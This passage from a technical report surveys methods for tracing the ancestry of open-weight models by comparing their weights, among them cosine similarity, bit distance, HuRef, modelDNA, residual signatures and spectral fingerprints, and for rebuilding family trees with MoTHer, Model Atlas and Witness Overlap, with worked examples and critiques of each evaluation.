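*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers some support for their pessimism. It examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a card, compared with about two thirds of all models in 2025, but the cards varied widely in quality and structure. Requiring every model to have a card could produce many more cards without much more information.

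The comparison with code documentation is less convincing as an argument against automatic recording. Programmers neglect comments, but they maintain package lists because the installer needs them. Adapters similarly record their parent model because the software has to load it. Nothing similar forces the maker of a fine-tuned model or a merge to name the parents, so a hub would have to rely on load paths, many of which point to a temporary folder.

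A hub could run the same scan on old uploads and recover a parent wherever the files still name one, so the objection about existing models is also only partly right. A rule that applied only to new uploads would help much more slowly. At about 2,500 new models a day, it would take three and a half years to cover as many models as Hugging Face already had in October 2026.

Neither a mandatory field nor an automatic scan would stop someone from entering a false parent. The hub would have to check the entry against the model itself to catch a false entry.

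## Testing whether two models share weights

The most direct way to check a model's declared parent, or to look for an undeclared one, is to compare weights. The result does not depend on what the uploader writes in the model card or configuration file.

### Why derivatives resemble their parents

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the model performs well. A huge number of sets of weights would work about equally well, and the random start largely determines which one training reaches. Two models with the same design but different random starts therefore end up with different weights, even with the same training text.

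Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work, so it usually moves them only a little. *ZipLLM* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies on this resemblance to store language models in less space. Wang and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, position by position, from those of three models fine-tuned from it. The differences were small and centred on zero. The differences were much larger when they subtracted Llama's weights from those of three models in the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, which has almost the same design as Llama.

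An early version of the paper, *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (2025), gives a typical standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.015 to 0.05 for a base model's weights and 0 to 0.02 for the changes made in fine-tuning.

### From identical files to similar numbers

The strictest test checks whether two files are identical by comparing their hashes, short codes that differ if any part of the files differs. Among 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues found 1.18 million duplicates, and a third of all repositories contained at least one. The hashes still match if someone renames a copy or rewrites its model card, but not if they change one weight or save the file in another number format.

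Hashing each tensor separately finds more shared weights than hashing whole files. In a sample of 1,742 language models, removing duplicate files reduced storage by 3.8%, while removing duplicate tensors reduced it by 11.1%. A fine-tuned model can contain exact copies of its parent's tensors if the developer trained only some of the layers.

Comparing tensor shapes quickly narrows down the candidates. Wang and colleagues assign models with different shapes to different families and compare the weights of the rest. Matching shapes prove little, because developers often copy a successful design. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) lists seven independently trained models with the same number of layers and width as Llama-2-7B. Differing shapes don't rule out descent either. Adding words to a model's vocabulary enlarges one of its tensors, and some quantization methods pack several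 weights into one stored number, which also changes the shape.

When two models' weights have the same shapes, a program can compare them position by position and measure how far apart they are. For example, we can compare four invented weights from the same positions in Alder, its fine-tuned child Birch, and the unrelated Willow, which in this example has the same design.

| Model | Weights |
|---|---|
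| Alder | 4, −2, 1, 3 |
| Birch | 4, −2, 2, 3 |
| Willow | 2, 3, −4, 1 |

Euclidean distance, or straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each position. Alder and Birch differ by 1 at a single position, so their distance is 1. Alder and Willow are √58, or about 7.6, apart. These distances are hard to interpret without knowing how large the weights are.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of size and compares only the directions of the two lists:

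$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity between Alder and Birch is 31 / (√30 × √33), or about 0.985. Between Alder and Willow it is 1/30, or about 0.03. A value of 1 means the weights point in the same direction, and 0 means no resemblance. With only four weights, two unrelated models could easily have a similarity of 0.5 by chance. With the 16.8 million weights of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the similarity between two random lists is typically within about 0.0002 of zero.

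Real models give results much like the invented ones. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B and its full-precision parent, and 0.003 against an unrelated model with the same shapes. Unrelated pairs can score somewhat higher, depending on which tensors are compared. Thakur and Khoury report 0.089 for Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 for Llama 3 and Mistral. One likely reason is that some weights, such as the scaling factors between layers, are positive in nearly every model.

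HuRef, a fingerprint that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, relies on the same regularity. They found that a model's weights barely change direction during training after pretraining. The simple version of their test, PCS, is the cosine between the two models' full sets of weights. Later studies use it as a baseline.

Heavy training weakens PCS. *REEF* (2024) compared Llama-2-7B with descendants that had trained on between 5 million and 700 billion further tokens (pieces of words). PCS already failed on WizardMath-7B, which had trained on 1.8 billion. That figure is unlikely to be a general limit, because the same amount of text can change the weights a lot or a little, depending on how large a step developers choose for each round of training.

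PCS also fails when the two models' weights no longer line up. Software can reorder the neurons, the units within a layer, and rearrange the connecting weights to match without changing the model's outputs. This is called a neuron permutation. Suppose each of Birch's four weights belongs to a different neuron, and a permutation puts the weights in the order 3, 4, −2, 2. Birch's cosine with Alder then falls from 0.985 to 0.25.

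Fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons, but ordinary file conversion can have an effect similar to reordering them. The standard converter to the GGUF format rearranges some rows in Llama-type models, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool has to undo this before making comparisons. When Thakur and Khoury reordered neurons in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each model's cosine similarity with its base fell by 0.93 to 0.99.

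HuRef's second measure, ICS, compares combinations of weight matrices that stay the same when neurons are reordered. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested both measures on reordered versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that PCS dropped clearly while ICS stayed stable. Deliberate disguise can still defeat some fingerprints, including a few that researchers had considered robust.

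### Counting the bits that differ

ZipLLM uses a measure called bit distance, which compares weights in the form in which the computer stores them. Most large language models use a 16-bit format, BF16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the rough size of the number (the exponent) and seven for its digits. Bit distance is the average number of bits that differ per weight:

$$D(w,\hat w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i,\hat w_i)$$

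Here n is the number of weights, and H is the number of differing bits in one pair. Two random 16-bit strings differ in eight bits on average.

Wang and colleagues computed the distance between every pair among 311 models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. When they linked pairs closer than a fixed distance, the models formed dense groups that mostly matched the families. Within a family, the weights differed mostly in their last few digits and almost never in sign. Between families, all bit positions except one or two exponent bits differed about equally often.

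The measure is crude for individual weights, because a tiny change can flip many bits. In BF16, the largest number below 1 (0.99609375) differs from 1 in eight of the sixteen bits, while the smallest number above 1 differs in only one. Averaging over billions of weights smooths this out.

The early version of the paper also uses the distance as a yes-or-no test. In a simulation, fine-tuned models were up to 6 bits from their base, and real pairs from different families were usually more than 6 bits apart. Wang and colleagues nevertheless set the cut-off at 4 bits, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which they count as separate families, are only about 4 bits apart. This cut-off classified 93.5% of pairs correctly. If the simulation is right, it must miss some heavily retrained derivatives.

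Bit distance has the same main weakness as cosine similarity, since it needs matching positions and fails when neurons change order. It also needs both models in the same number format, so a quantized copy has to be converted back first, and the rounding adds differences.

### Summaries of each layer

Other methods reduce each layer to a few numbers and compare those. The anonymous group that accused Huawei in 2025 took the standard deviation of the values in each layer's attention matrices, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. They then calculated the correlation between two models' curves, where 1 means the curves rise and fall together perfectly. Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.927. According to the group, unrelated pairs score roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

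This measure survives a good deal of further training. It also survives neuron permutation, because a list of numbers has the same standard deviation in any order. (Bin Adil and Aamir include it among the measures that reordering defeats, which seems to be a mistake.)

The method's weakness is that unrelated models can have similar curves. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, applied it to 27 pairs of independently trained models, such as Llama and Mistral. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored above the 0.927 found in the Huawei case. The highest, Llama-2-7B with DeepSeek-LLM-7B, reached 0.956. Chen and colleagues may not have calculated the score exactly as the anonymous group did, and their result doesn't clear Huawei, but it suggests that 0.927 was much weaker evidence than it appeared at the time.

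Singular values give more detail than a single standard deviation. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts, listed from largest to smallest. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Swapping its rows changes every entry but not the singular values, so permuting neurons doesn't change this list, called the spectrum.

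Spectra partly reflect how a developer trains models, so unrelated models trained in similar ways can have similar spectra. Chen and colleagues found closely matching spectra in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are from the same series but differ in size. In Thakur and Khoury's tests on small language models, all with the same design and training text, a distance based on singular values had an AUROC of only 0.73, while plain cosine had an AUROC of 1. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

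### How modelDNA compares samples

modelDNA, which Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, combines several of these measures and reads only a small part of each model. It has to read the same positions in every model, since a cosine between weights from different positions would be meaningless.

The program first translates tensor names into standard roles, such as "attention query", because developers use different names for the same part. It then computes a seed from the role, the layer number and a fixed starting number, and a random-number generator uses that seed to pick 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights from the tensor. The positions of these blocks don't depend on the weights' values or the uploader's names, so the program samples the same positions in any two models whose tensors have the same shapes. It also determines which parts of the file it needs before fetching them.

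Each tensor yields about 524,000 weights, which is plenty for estimating a cosine. If two tensors are unrelated, chance would typically shift the estimate by about 0.001.

A complete fingerprint has four parts:

- the spread of values in each layer
- the sampled weights, for computing cosine
- the layers' short lists of scaling factors and offsets, which the program reads in full
- the 32 largest singular values of matrices in some of the layers

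The program compares these with stored fingerprints of 37 base models and combines the results into one probability of descent. If it can't compute a measure, for example because the shapes differ, it uses the average for unrelated pairs, so a missing measure doesn't count as evidence of descent. A probability of at least 0.90 counts as a match, and one between 0.50 and 0.90 is inconclusive.

### The LineageBench test

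Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on LineageBench, a set of 15 real models from six families. They took the correct answers from the developers' own documents, such as technical reports and release notes, rather than from the base_model field, because the tool is meant to check that field. If an uploader had named the wrong parent there, a correct result from the tool would have counted as an error.

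The fifteen models include community fine-tunes such as Zephyr-7B-β, official chat versions of Llama 3, Gemma and others, and two models with heavy further pretraining, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The tool compared every model with eight candidate parents. The score excludes a model with added layers and a 4-bit copy in a packed format because the tool cannot compare them properly, which leaves 13 positives. The 107 hard negatives are pairings of these models with wrong parents from other families and pairs of unrelated candidate parents.

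The tool made no errors. It ranked the correct parent first for all 13 models and matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability for a related pair was 0.9426, for Google's gemma-2b-it, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.6596. The lowest probability among the community fine-tunes was 0.998, and among the models with further pretraining it was 0.9796.

These results are good, but the test is small. Even if the 107 negatives were independent, a true false-positive rate of almost 3% could produce no errors in about one test in twenty. The same few models appear in many pairs, so the negatives aren't independent and the real uncertainty is greater. The highest-scoring negative also falls between 0.50 and 0.90, so the tool would have called that pair inconclusive instead of unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir describe this range as empty in their data, which doesn't fit their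 own figure.

The negative examples leave out wrong parents from the same family, such as Mistral-7B version 0.3 paired with a model made from version 0.1. This is fair for testing whether two models are related, because such pairs are related.

### Residual signatures

The fingerprint that Thakur and Khoury propose avoids the problem of neuron order without relying on spectra. Language models consist of blocks, and each block computes a correction and adds it to its input. In the simplest case, one matrix, W_in, feeds the input to the block's neurons, and a second, W_out, turns their activity into the correction. Multiplying the two gives a square matrix:

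$$M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$$

Each entry of M is a sum over all the neurons in the block, so reordering the neurons doesn't change M.

M can't serve as a fingerprint yet, because training gives it a similar feature in every model. The entries on its diagonal tend to share a common value, often a negative one. Thakur and Khoury tried to identify related models from the strength of this feature alone and got an AUROC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. They therefore subtract the average of the diagonal entries from each of them:

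$$R = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\, I$$

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, d is the number of diagonal entries, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M has rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), the diagonal averages −2, and subtracting that from each diagonal entry gives R with rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1). The final score is the average cosine between the R matrices of the two models' best-matching pairs of blocks. In one test, subtracting the diagonal average reduced the average similarity of independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

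Thakur and Khoury built two main test sets from models they trained themselves. One has 52 pairs of very small networks, 30 related and 22 unrelated. The other has 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights, trained on simple stories, of which 21 are related. The new score and plain cosine both reached an AUROC of 1 on both sets, so the new score was no more accurate on unmodified files. Its advantage appeared after reordering, which did not change the new score.

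In the set of language models, the scores depended on what had happened to the model:

| Kind of model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Adapter added to the weights | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independently trained | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model in this set scored above 0.004. The margin was narrower in a larger set of 159 pairs of small networks. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.58, after 85% of the weights were removed, and the highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.20.

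They also compared Llama-2-7B with ten public models. Its official chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna-7B, a community fine-tune, 0.996. CodeLlama-7B scored only 0.336 after its long further training on code. The seven independently trained models all came out close to zero, with OpenLLaMA highest at 0.0004. (The text of the paper puts all seven below 0.00005, but its own table gives the higher figure for OpenLLaMA.)

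CodeLlama still scores far above every unrelated model, but the threshold depends on having enough unrelated models with the same design. With only seven, the lowest possible p-value is 1/8, which most scientists would not accept as significant.

### Spectral fingerprints

Chen and colleagues tried to identify a model's developer as well as its ancestry. They sorted 57 real pairs of models into three groups. In 27 pairs, different organisations had trained the models independently. In 10, the models belonged to the same series but had different sizes, like Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the remaining 20, both models came from the same base. The reported total of over 110 pairs also counts a copy of each pair with a little random noise added, and these copies provide little new evidence.

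The main score, Trace, takes the square root of the sum of each matrix's squared singular values and compares how the result varies across the layers of two models. If the models have different numbers of layers, it stretches the shorter curve. The paper presents Trace as a spectral measure, but the sum of the squared singular values always equals the sum of the squared entries. For weights that average about zero, Trace is practically the per-layer spread used by the older method, multiplied by a constant. Its scores probably differ from the older method's because it covers more kinds of matrix and averages their results.

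Trace separated same-series pairs from independent ones with an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.655 for the older spread method. But models of different sizes in one series don't normally share weights, so this result is mostly about identifying a model's maker rather than its ancestry.

The useful comparison for judging descent is between the 20 pairs of models with a common base and the 27 independent pairs. The table includes AWM, a 2025 method that pairs up the best-matching layers of two models and then compares their attention matrices.

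| Measure | Lowest score with a common base | Highest score for independent models |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.997 | 0.008 |
| HuRef | 0.996 | 0.385 |
| Per-layer spread | 0.997 | 0.956 |
| Trace | 0.997 | 0.622 |

All four measures separate the two groups completely, and AWM has by far the widest gap. The gap for per-layer spread is so narrow that a slightly low threshold would produce false matches. The positives are fairly easy, because none of them had as much further training as CodeLlama.

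Among AWM's ten same-series pairs, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.67, while the other nine pairs scored at most 0.084. This may be because the developers built Mixtral from Mistral's weights, in which case the pair belongs in the common-base group.

The noisy copies reveal a weakness in Trace. Noise lowered the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from 0.617 to 0.029, and the score for Mistral and Mixtral from 0.868 to 0.426. The pairs with a common base stayed at 0.998 or above.

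A second score, subspace alignment, measures how far a matrix's main directions have turned. It is meant for pairs of models already known to share a base. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on a tenth of a 52,000-instruction dataset, and 0.889 against a version fine-tuned on the full dataset. Quantization also lowers the score, to 0.947 at 8 bits and 0.357 at 4 bits for Qwen2.5-7B, so a low score can't show what kind of change took place.

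### Hard cases

How to classify Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 depends as much on the definition of a family as on the measurement. Their bit distance is about 4, well below what Wang and colleagues found for independently trained models, and chance could hardly produce it across eight billion weights. Meta more likely trained one from the other, or both from a common ancestor. In that case they are related in the sense used here, and a test that links them is right. Wang and colleagues, however, count them as separate families and lowered their cut-off to keep them apart, so scoring the test by family name would count that link as an error.

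Bin Adil and Aamir's tool correctly traced Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b to Llama-2-7B but classified it as a quantized copy, when it is a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that their cosine similarity to the original weights was 0.9998. The two models also use different 16-bit number formats, and the tool classifies a pair as a conversion when the cosine is above 0.999 and the format has changed.

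The tool can also make the opposite mistake. Rounding weights to 4 bits or fewer changes them about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool labels these quantized copies as fine-tuned and adds a warning. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest examining the differences between the weights instead of relying on cosine similarity. A simple quantization scheme, for example, moves each weight by at most half a rounding step, a limit that fine-tuning doesn't have.

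SOLAR-10.7B is a derivative that most of these methods can't compare with its parent. Its developers extended a model from 32 layers to 48 by repeating some of its layers, then continued training. modelDNA reported the different layer counts and returned "no match". Bin Adil and Aamir call this honest, but a user could easily take it to mean that SOLAR is unrelated to the candidates. The tool's "insufficient" verdict would fit better. Thakur and Khoury's method also requires equal layer counts and returns "incompatible".

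Comparing layers one at a time might solve this. Thakur and Khoury copied between 0 and 16 blocks of a 16-block network into an unrelated one, and their score closely followed the number of copied blocks. They didn't test the method on networks with different numbers of blocks.

As expected, Thakur and Khoury's students, which were distilled from a random start, scored 0.002 against their teachers, about the same as independent models. The students weren't very good imitations, since they agreed with the teacher's top choice of next word only 1.4 percentage points more often than an independent model did. A closer imitation would presumably score about as low.

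DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was also trained on the outputs of a teacher, DeepSeek-R1, but it started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen and colleagues compared it with the Qwen model and got a Trace score of 0.999, which correctly identifies the Qwen model as its parent but doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 was its teacher.

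## Finding the direct parent and the direction of descent

Comparing weights can show that a group of models belongs to one family. To draw the family's tree, a program also has to work out which pairs are parent and child, and which model in each pair came first.

### Why the closest model may not be the parent

A model's weights may be more similar to a sibling's than to its parent's. This can happen when a developer runs a parameter sweep, fine-tuning the same parent several times on the same data with slightly different settings. The obvious rule of naming the model with the most similar weights as the parent can then pick a sibling instead.

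Suppose the maker of Birch uploads two versions from a sweep, and every model has only two weights.

| Model | Weights | Distance from Alder | Distance from Birch-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1, 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Birch-1 | 4, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Birch-2 | 5, 5 | 5.7 | 1 |

The rule names each Birch as the other's parent and misses Alder altogether. It can contradict itself like this because distance has no direction.

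Two siblings that have moved equally far from their parent are closer to each other than to the parent only when the cosine between their changes is above 0.5. That seems unusual. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) fine-tuned an image model three times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and the siblings were still farther from one another than from the parent.

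It does happen on Hugging Face, though, even among siblings from different developers. *Witness Overlap* includes three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B from three accounts, and the cosine between any two of their changes is at least 0.9999. Perhaps all three uploaders followed the same tutorial, or two of them uploaded copies of the third's work.

### MoTHer

The method that Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen proposed is called MoTHer, short for Model Tree Heritage Recovery. It was an early attempt to rebuild whole trees from weights alone, and later studies use it as a baseline. It has four steps:

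1. Sort the models into families by the distances between their weights.
2. Within each family, measure the distance between every two models.
3. Compute each model's kurtosis, which gives a clue to direction.
4. Find the cheapest tree that connects the whole family.

Kurtosis measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. For each layer, the program averages the fourth powers of the weights' deviations from their mean μ, then divides by the square of their variance. The model's score is the sum over its layers:

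$$k = \sum_{l} \frac{E\left[(w_l-\mu_l)^4\right]}{\left(E\left[(w_l-\mu_l)^2\right]\right)^2}$$

If a layer has eight weights, four equal to −1 and four equal to 1, it has no extreme values and its kurtosis is 1. If six are 0 and the other two are −3 and 3, its kurtosis is 4.

In their experiments, kurtosis rose almost steadily while a model trained on broad, general data and fell almost steadily during fine-tuning on a narrow task. They suggest that general data needs a wider variety of weights than a specialised task does. In a family of fine-tuned models, a parent should therefore have higher kurtosis than its child. The rule reverses if the child received more general training, so the user must specify which kind of training each model had. The user must also supply the number of families for the first step.

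The program then gives every possible arrow a score, which is the distance between the two models plus a penalty if the arrow runs against the kurtosis rule. The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance, so a strong similarity can outweigh it. A standard algorithm uses these scores to find the minimum directed spanning tree, which is the set of arrows with the lowest total score that starts from one root and gives every other model exactly one parent.

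In the sweep example, the correct tree has arrows from Alder to both Birches, with a total edge weight of 5 + 5.7 = 10.7. A chain from Alder to Birch-1 to Birch-2 totals only 6, or about 7.2 if the second arrow incurs a penalty. MoTHer would therefore wrongly choose the chain.

For models made by adding an adapter to the parent's weights, MoTHer replaces ordinary distance with rank, the number of independent directions in which two matrices differ. An adapter of rank 16 changes each matrix by at most rank 16, while two siblings made this way can differ by up to rank 32, which makes it easier to tell siblings from parents. Using ordinary distance instead lowered accuracy on adapters of varying rank from 100% to 78%.

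Most of the tests used image classifiers that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, so they knew the true trees. Each of the four main groups had five trees of 21 models, all with the same design but unrelated roots. An arrow counted as correct only if both the pair and the direction were right.

| How the children were made | Correct arrows |
|---|---|
| Adapters of varying rank | 100% |
| Adapters of equal rank | 96% |
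| Full fine-tuning | 94% |
| A mixture of adapters and full fine-tuning | 83% |

The text gives 90% accuracy for the mixture, which matches the average across its five trees. On a deeper tree of 121 models in five generations, accuracy was 79%.

MoTHer also recovered three of the four links among versions 1.1 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. It mistakenly identified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings. For this test, the researchers reversed the kurtosis rule because they regarded each version as a more general model than the last. Someone who didn't know that history could have inferred the wrong direction of descent.

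These families were much tidier than those on a public hub. Every parent in the main groups had exactly four children, and there were no merges or re-uploaded copies.

### The Model Atlas algorithm

In the 2025 paper that introduced the Model Atlas, Horwitz and colleagues dropped kurtosis and used upload dates to decide direction. They also added rules for patterns they had noticed on Hugging Face. Their program works through a family as follows:

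1. Sort the models by upload date and make the earliest one the root.
2. If several models have identical weights, keep one and assume that the others have no children.
3. Assume that quantized copies have no children.
4. If a merge's parents are already known, use them.
5. Compare each remaining model with its five nearest neighbours and choose a parent.

The date rule is based on the finding that the parent has the earlier date in 99.73% of declared links. In the same data, 99.41% of quantized models had no children. Developers usually prefer to build on the full-precision original because it performs better.

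A quantized copy is almost exactly as far from every other model as its original is, so without the rule for quantized copies, the program could easily attach the original's children to the copy. However, the 99.41% is a share of models, not links, so a few popular quantized copies could still have many children, and the program would give all of them the wrong parent.

The last step has to handle checkpoint chains as well as sweeps. A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model saved during training. In an uploaded series of checkpoints, each one's parent is the checkpoint before it. In a sweep, every model's parent is the shared starting point. Horwitz and colleagues call the first pattern a "snake" and the second a "fan".

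The program distinguishes a series of successive checkpoints from a sweep by comparing weight distance with the time between uploads. If a developer uploads one checkpoint a day, the fifth day's model will be closest to the fourth day's, a little farther from the third day's, and so on, so distance and time rise together. In a sweep, the closest sibling could have been uploaded on any day.

If the correlation between distance and time is high, the program treats the model as part of a chain and attaches it to its nearest earlier neighbour. If the correlation is low, the program treats it as part of a sweep and chooses the oldest of the five neighbours. For Birch-2, the oldest is Alder, the correct parent. When the five neighbours are at clearly different distances, the program skips this check and picks the nearest earlier model.

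The cut-off for a high correlation is the level that 40% of a family's models exceed, so it varies by family. Some models will therefore be classified as members of a chain even in a family without chains.

Large sweeps are a bigger problem. If a model has five siblings that are all closer to it than its parent is, the parent isn't among its five nearest neighbours, so the program can't choose it.

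### Results on three families

Horwitz and colleagues tested the algorithm on the families of two language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and one image generator, Stable Diffusion 2. They also removed one rule at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 78.87% | 80.44% | 85.10% |
| No rule for quantized copies | 70.57% | 36.59% | 84.85% |
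| No rule for duplicates | 67.85% | 75.28% | 88.76% |
| No separation of chains and sweeps | 75.09% | 76.03% | 71.72% |
| No rule on date order | 75.47% | 80.13% | 80.86% |
| No special treatment of merges | 76.95% | 76.61% | 84.85% |
| MoTHer | 32.81% | 19.32% | 50.51% |
| Same parent for every model | 15.03% | 25.00% | 36.75% |

The full algorithm did far better than MoTHer on all three families. On Llama, MoTHer did worse than the crude method in the last row, which gives every model the parent that already has the most children.

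The rule for quantized copies added 44 points on Llama and almost none on Stable Diffusion, presumably because people quantize language models much more often. Separating chains from sweeps helped Stable Diffusion most, by over 13 points.

Removing the rule on date order lowered the score by a surprisingly small 0.3 to 4.2 points. But the rule for chains and sweeps also uses dates and may have made up for some of the loss.

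Removing the rule for duplicates raised the Stable Diffusion score by 3.7 points, although Horwitz and colleagues write that every rule contributes to the accuracy. This may be because their published pseudocode gives a duplicate the same parent as the original. That answer would count as wrong if the duplicate's uploader had declared the original as its parent.

### Scoring against declared parents

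This test took its reference answers from the base_model field, which uploaders fill in, so the scores measure how often the program agrees with uploaders. Some uploaders may have named the root instead of the parent.

This may happen often. In 2024, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen read 500 randomly chosen model cards and estimated that, among cards with useful information about a model's origin, fewer than half named the actual parent. Many named only the root. The estimate is rough and covers whole cards rather than the base_model field, but people who name the root in the card may well enter it in the field too.

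Even a modest error rate in the labels makes the scores much less certain. If the program agrees with 80% of the labels and 10% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if it repeated all the uploaders' mistakes, to 90%, if it found the right parent wherever the label was wrong.

The program's rules and the labels used to test them both come from uploaders' declarations. Horwitz and colleagues found the patterns for dates and quantized copies in declared links, then tested the rules on other people's declarations from the same hub. If uploaders rarely name a quantized copy as the parent, for example, the data will contain too few quantized models with children, and a rule that they have none will score better than it should.

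The researchers also removed some models, which changed the shape of the families. To avoid downloading tens of thousands of models, they kept at most three childless children of each parent, chosen at random. They also removed any model whose download failed.

Keeping only three childless siblings makes the test easier in one respect. It removes most of the models in a large sweep, so the parent is much more likely to be among a model's five nearest neighbours. The parent could be much harder to find on the full hub, where a popular model can have thousands of children.

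In another respect, the test is harder because it leaves out most of the models whose direct parent is the root. In the declared links of more than 314,000 models, over 96% of vision models and 55% of language models are a single step from the root. On a complete family of image models, naming the root as everyone's parent might therefore agree with far more labels than the 36.75% in the table, and perhaps with more than the algorithm does.

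The program also received the known parents of merges, which merging software usually lists in the model card. The advantage was small, since treating merges like other models lowered the score by at most 3.8 points. But undocumented models lack this information.

How well the algorithm works on the roughly 70% of models with no declared parent is therefore unknown. It cannot report that a parent is missing from the hub, so it would choose another model from the same family, probably a grandparent or a sibling. It would also assign only one parent to an undeclared merge. A fair test would need real, untidy families whose developers have records of how they made each model.

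### When upload dates mislead

Upload dates are useful because uploaders don't type them in. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, created_at is the date the repository was created. Repositories created before 2 March 2022 all carry that date, so the field can't show the order in which those models appeared. This affects some important families, including BERT's and GPT-2's, whose early derivatives may have the same date as their parents.

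The date of a repository can also differ from that of the weights inside it. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a study of what small models can do, takes each model's creation date from the upload of its config.json file. The study gives the example of a developer who creates a model in September 2022, improves it in June 2023 and uploads the new version to the same repository. The improved weights then appear to date from 2022. They would also appear older than any model released in between, even one they were made from.

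A developer could deliberately mislead anyone who orders models by repository creation date. If they created an empty repository in January and filled it in June with a disguised derivative of a model released in March, the derivative would look like the ancestor. The hub keeps a history of changes to the weight files, and the dates of those changes would be better evidence.

Sorting by date can also cause the opposite mistake of missing a parent that was uploaded after its children. A company may publish a chat model first and release the base model it was trained from months later. The same happens with replacement copies. The archive copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared after thousands of the original's derivatives, so a program that sorts by date would never identify it as their parent.

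Such cases are rare among declared links, although the 2025 analysis found more than a thousand. Nobody knows how common they are among undeclared links.

### Using a third model to find the direction

A method that *Witness Overlap* introduced in September 2026 finds the direction of descent from weights alone. To decide which of two related models is the parent, it brings in a third member of the family, the witness. It looks at the other two models from each candidate's position and measures the cosine between the two directions:

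$$C(A;B,W) = \cos(B-A,\; W-A)$$

Here A is the candidate, B is the other model in the pair, and W is the witness. Different fine-tuning runs usually change a parent's weights in unrelated directions, so the cosine at the parent should be close to zero. From a child's position, the parent and a sibling lie in partly the same direction, because reaching either one means undoing the child's own changes. The method therefore picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent.

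Suppose Alder is at (0, 0), Birch at (3, 0) and Cedar, the witness, at (0, 4). From Alder, the directions to Birch and Cedar are at right angles, so the cosine is 0. From Birch, the directions to Alder and Cedar are (−3, 0) and (−3, 4), so the cosine is 0.6. The method correctly picks Alder.

In any triangle, the largest angle is opposite the longest side. For a single tensor, the rule therefore amounts to picking whichever model is closer to the witness. Cedar is 4 from Alder and 5 from Birch. On real models, the method averages the cosines over many tensors, so it may not always pick the model that is closer overall.

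The main test used 176 language models in 16 families, each with one base model and 7 to 14 descendants. A second version of the method compares only the 16 strongest directions of change in each tensor. The table also gives results for MoTHer and for a simple rule that picks the model with the smaller weights overall.

| Method | Correct direction | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Witness Overlap, full cosine | 95.3% | 93.8% |
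| Witness Overlap, 16 directions | 93.5% | 100% |
| Smaller weights | 76.9% | 18.8% |
| MoTHer | 74.4% | 18.8% |

The direction scores come from 1,542 decisions about 160 parent-child pairs, with each decision based on a single witness. Averaging over all available witnesses raised the scores to 99.4% for the full cosine and 100% for the other version. The method also worked fairly well on a few families of image generators and models that handle both images and text, with direction scores between 85% and 100%.

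The upload date alone did better on declared links in the 2025 analysis than a single witness did here. The two tests used different models, but a witness is probably most useful where dates are missing or suspect. Using a witness requires at least one relative outside the pair, so it can't help with an isolated pair.

Nearly all the families in the test had one base model and a set of direct children, so finding the parent meant recognising the root. The test therefore largely avoids a problem that arises in taller trees. Suppose the question is whether Alder or Birch is the parent of the other, and the witness is Fir, which was made from Birch. Fir is closer to Birch, so the method would make Birch the parent of Alder, even if Alder was the parent.

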